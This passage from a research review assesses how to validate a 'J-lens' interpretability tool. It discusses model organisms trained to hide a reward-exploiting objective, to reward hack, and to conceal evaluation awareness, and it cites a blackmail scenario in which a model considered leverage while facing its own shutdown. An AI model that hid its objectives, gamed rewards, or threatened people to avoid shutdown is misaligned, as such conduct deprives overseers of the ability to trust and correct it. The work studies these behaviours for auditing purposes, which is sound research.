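| Fix the lens recipe, layers, cutoffs and word lists | The researchers chose the settings that worked best | The effect disappears under the fixed settings |
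| Use new prompts, and other models that can do the tasks | The effect belongs to the original prompts or to Claude | The effect is absent from most of them |
| Measure outcomes from the model's answers | The lens creates the effect it measures | The readings change but the answers don't |
| Compare J-lens vectors with equally influential wordless directions | Later layers respond to any influential direction | The wordless directions work as well |
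| Select by another workspace property and test for report | Selecting for words hid the rest of the store | The model cannot report most of what it selects |

The first step matters because there are many settings to choose from. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, a word counts as present if it ranks first, or in the top 3, 5, 10 or 25, depending on the experiment. The measurements cover layers 38–92, 38–83, 38–79 or 38–54. There may be a good reason for each choice, and the team checked that the cutoff made little difference for the word lists. But five cutoffs and four ranges give 20 versions of the same measurement. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false positive, there would be a 64 per cent chance of at least one. The real figure would be lower because the versions overlap.

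A new model needs its own lens, so researchers should keep the recipe fixed, including the text corpus and the layer positions as a share of the model's depth. They also need a rule for listed words that aren't single tokens in the new vocabulary.

A similar arrangement of J-lens vectors in a second model shouldn't count as a replication. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds that these arrangements approximately match between language and vision models, up to a rotation. Models may arrange concepts similarly because they have learned about the same world, whether or not they keep those concepts in a workspace.

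### Matching the comparison directions

The control with arbitrary output directions, proposed earlier, needs directions that influence the output as much as J-lens vectors do. Ostrow and colleagues show that this influence has three parts. For a direction v of length 1, the size of its average effect on the final layer is

|Jv| = a · ρ_τ · ρ_c

Here, a is the average size of the response, ρ_τ measures how similar the response is across later positions, and ρ_c measures how similar it is across texts. Both ρ values lie between 0 and 1.

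A control matched only on the product can be misleading. Suppose a J-lens vector has a = 2 and both ρ values equal to 1, while a wordless direction has a = 8 and both ρ values equal to 0.5. Both products are 2, but the typical response to the wordless direction is four times as large and points in different directions in different texts. The wordless direction might fail to change an answer from "8" to "6" simply because it disrupts the model. Researchers should match all three factors, the size of the change, and how often the direction is active in ordinary text. Ostrow and colleagues tested their theory only on toy models, so researchers would have to measure the factors in each large model.

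Close matching also limits what the comparison can show. If a representation belongs to a workspace because later layers respond to it strongly and consistently, the matched wordless directions may belong to the workspace too. Their success would refute the idea that words have a special role, but not the idea that a shared store exists.

Researchers also have to decide how much better than the controls a J-lens vector should do. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) is a precedent from research on circuits. It turned the idea of a circuit into hypotheses that data could reject. A perfect circuit should do the task as well as the whole model, leave nothing relevant behind when removed, and contain no unnecessary connections. Two circuits written into a network by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, one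 passed two tests, one passed a single test, and two passed none.

Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with random ones, and could make the comparison harder by using larger random circuits. For the J-lens, one could compare the J-lens vector in each swap with 99 matched wordless directions. If it were no different from them, it would rank first only 1 time in 100.

The number of prompts matters too. Suppose J-lens swaps change 60 per cent of answers and wordless swaps change 50 per cent. If each figure comes from a separate set of 90 prompts, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so the 10-point difference could be due to chance. With 400 prompts in each set, the margin is about 7 points. Researchers could announce beforehand that an advantage of at least 20 points would support a special role for words, less than 10 would count against it, and anything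 in between would leave the question open.

Such announcements would answer one of Nanda's concerns. He thinks the workspace hypothesis led to useful predictions about the lens, but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after the results are known.

### Models with a planted secret

Another kind of validation uses models that researchers have trained to have a known property. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes two such tests.

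One test uses the model mentioned above that exploits biases in the systems that score its answers. Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained it to act as though, for example, these systems give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and to hide its objective from users. Gurnee and colleagues gave this model and a baseline without the objective three kinds of prompt: neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests that invited a biased answer, such as one for a banana bread recipe, and questions about the model itself. They recorded whether "reward" or "bias" ranked in the top 25 at the start of the reply.

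Both words appeared consistently in the trained model on all three kinds of prompt, most often on those that invited a biased answer. Neither appeared in the baseline on any prompt. The lens therefore detected something that training had added and the prompts didn't mention. But this may have been the topic of the training rather than its objective. A better baseline would be a model trained on the same material about reward and bias that hadn't learned to act on it.

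The team's other test comes close to this comparison. It uses a model that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues first trained on synthetic documents about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then taught the model to hack, and safety training partly corrected this. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, Gurnee and colleagues counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in the lens's top 10. With the reply forced to begin with "I", they found essentially none in a baseline model but many after the document training. The count rose after reinforcement learning and fell after safety training.

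The rise and fall suggest that the readings partly follow the model's behaviour. But someone who saw these words in an unfamiliar model couldn't tell whether it had learned to deceive or had only been trained on text about deception.

In both tests, the team also knew what to look for. A blind version would give auditors the readouts from, say, twenty models, some with planted objectives and some without, and ask them to identify any planted objectives. That would measure false alarms as well as successes. A single baseline model gives little information about false alarms, however many prompts it answers.

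### When the answer changes from prompt to prompt

A planted objective is present in every conversation, but auditors often want to know what a model recognised in a particular one. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and to stop mentioning evaluation in its written reasoning. Auditors could then check a tool's reading of each response against the symbol.

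They tested 22 ways of scoring J-lens readouts, the simplest of which was to add up the probabilities of evaluation-related words. They also tested ten linear probes and activation oracles. They built every tool on the original model, so that none could learn what § meant, and averaged the lens scores over layers taken from the published workspace range. They read the activations before the symbol appeared. No method recovered the label reliably.

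This test meets several conditions of the protocol. The answer key doesn't come from the lens, the layers were fixed without using it, and the test could have succeeded. The result counts against relying on the J-lens to detect evaluation awareness in individual conversations. But the lens came from the original model, and the later training may have changed the representations it needed to read.

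The symbol isn't a perfect answer key either. When a system prompt told the trained model that it belonged to a family of models that use §, the model produced it on 99.7 per cent of MMLU exam questions and 5 per cent of harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Adding that the conversation was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3 per cent, so the idea of evaluation does affect whether the symbol appears. But on a set of scenarios about misbehaving AI agents, the same addition raised the rate only from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. The model had been told it was being evaluated, so a missing symbol doesn't always mean that it was unaware.

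The negative result is compatible with the earlier finding that making test prompts more realistic lowered the average of a two-word lens score, because a measure can track a property well across large groups and still be nearly useless for a single conversation. Suppose the score is on average 0.3 standard deviations higher on test prompts than on realistic ones. With thousands of prompts, the difference in averages would be unmistakable. But given one prompt of each kind, the test prompt would score higher only 58 per cent of the time.

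### Does a tool help to predict what the model will do?

Natural behaviour has no planted answer, but researchers can change the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this idea to build CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). CHIVE samples 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and has another model flag unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then investigates the cause by editing the prompt and sampling 30 new responses to each version.

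In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the wrong output range in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because it took the parameter names literally. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

These experiments provide known answers for judging interpretability tools. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original conversation and a claim that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It estimates the probability that the claim is true. To keep the answers clear, the team counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15.

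The baseline predictor sees only the conversation. The other predictors can also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. They may read activations but not change them, because an intervention would come close to running the experiment they are supposed to predict. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

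| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The team also found no improvement on Qwen3-8B, with more tool calls, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts. A Claude model had run the investigations behind the claims, so using predictors from other companies also addressed a possible circularity.

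The tools did change the predictors' answers. The NLA lowered Opus's accuracy on true claims from 73 to 63 per cent and raised it on false claims from 74 to 81 per cent, mostly by making it less likely to predict that an edit would matter. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streaming channel that the user hadn't named, and it chose "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

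The main problem seems to be that the tools describe concepts but not the relationships between them. Of 479 true claims, only three had NLA output that explicitly identified the edited feature as the cause of the behaviour. The output often contained weaker hints, but these added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation.

Karvonen and colleagues did not test the J-lens, although its readouts would fit their design. The lens may well have the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. If the lens improved predictions, its readings would be useful, but this wouldn't show that they come from a workspace. If it didn't, the readings might still be accurate but add nothing the predictor couldn't infer from the conversation.

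That second possibility matters for the case studies in which the J-lens seems to reveal a model's thoughts. In the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as Sonnet 4.5 read the emails about the executive's affair, and "threat" and "survival" as the model read about its own shutdown. Most people who read the same emails would think of similar words. To see what the lens adds, one could ask another model to list 25 likely thoughts from the text alone and compare that list with the lens's output.

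Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison for four published discoveries that used an NLA. They gave Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 a description of the puzzling behaviour but no activations. Each model named the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. In their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), they recommend stating which conclusions a reader could have reached from the transcript and which came only from the tool. They still think such tools can provide evidence about internal states that no other method can obtain, but they would treat causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until experiments confirm them.

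### The limits of planted examples

The kinds of tools that failed on CHIVE had helped in earlier tests with planted secrets. Karvonen and colleagues note that narrow training can keep its subject active all the time. An auditor can then look for words that don't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually a feature of the prompt itself, such as a parameter called "max". They also cite evidence that results on planted examples depend heavily on the training method.

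These tests vary widely in the money, computation and effort they require. A CHIVE evaluation run costs about $3,300 in fees for the investigating model, or $1.90 per investigation, not counting computer time for the model under study. To train their model to use the symbol, Donnelly and colleagues generated about 164,000 synthetic documents, totaling 90 million tokens, before two further stages of training. Making a J-lens takes comparatively little computation. Nanda estimates that it takes one backward pass per prompt for each dimension of the residual stream, or 50,000 passes for ten short prompts and 5,000 dimensions. Reverse selection takes more computation if someone first has to train an SAE, while writing down the failure criteria takes almost no effort.

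None of the planted secrets is a workspace, so recovering them can't validate the workspace claim. Researchers would need to test the J-lens on a network in which they know whether a workspace exists. Others have proposed transformers with a built-in bottleneck through which separate modules share information. Researchers could train such a model, have analysts apply the J-lens without knowing where the bottleneck is, and see whether the analysts find its contents.

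The comparison model would have to lack a workspace. An ordinary trained transformer may have developed one by itself, and an untrained network lacks too many other things as well. A better choice would be a small network written by hand, like the circuits that passed all of Shi and colleagues' tests, with the separate routes described earlier for naming the spider and giving its number of legs. If the lens analysis also found a workspace in this network, its usual signs of one would be unreliable. If it found one only in the network with the bottleneck, the method would have passed a test it could have failed, but only on networks far smaller and simpler than Claude.
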